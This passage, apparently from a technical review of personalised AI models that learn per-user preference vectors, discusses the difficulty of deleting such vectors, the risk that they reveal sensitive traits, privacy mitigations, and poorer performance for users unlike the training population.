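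The system can easily reset a user's variable to the prior or to a generic vector, but the user then loses whatever the system had learned correctly. To delete the variable properly, the operator must also delete the choices it was inferred from, or an encoder could compute the same vector again. Even then, if those choices were part of the training data, the shared base functions or the encoder may still reflect them, and removing this influence could require retraining.

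A user variable can reveal sensitive traits even if nobody intended it to record them. Suppose 10% of users have a certain illness, and some pattern in the variable occurs in 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. Seeing the pattern raises the probability of illness from 10% to 31%, and a second, independent pattern of the same kind raises it to 64%. The risk is plausible because VISTA predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey better from their own variable than from a generic one, so the variable contained information about their values.

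Storing the variable on the user's device would reduce the risk, but the system that writes the answers still has to use it. Adding random noise to the numbers would hide some traits but also reduce accuracy, because the same numbers encode both tastes and traits. Personalised systems may also collect more information over time. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people's disclosures about themselves increased faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, although the effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis.

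### Users unlike those in the training data

Most of these safeguards work less well for people with unusual tastes. The population reward reflects the people who supplied the training data, so it isn't a neutral fallback for someone unlike them. In PRISM-X, the personalised model would give a new user a generic vector that represents what PRISM's mostly Western, English-speaking participants had in common. Kirk and colleagues tested the model only on people whose earlier ratings were in its training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the generic vector works for new users.

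A system can't easily detect that it is serving such a person badly. A model that correctly predicts 60% of a typical user's choices will get about 11 out of 19 right, compared with nine or ten by guessing. Chance alone often moves the count by two in either direction, so 19 choices can't reliably distinguish a user whose choices the model can predict from one whose choices it can't.

Written instructions let people ask for things that no base function measures, but they only help if the model follows them well. In PRISM-X, participants rated models with personal information in the prompt 3.6 points out of 100 lower than the same kind of model without it, largely because the responses were shorter. These were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may use such information better.

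Recruiting more varied people to supply training choices addresses the cause more directly but costs more. It may also require many people with a rare taste, because a few have little influence on the shared base functions.
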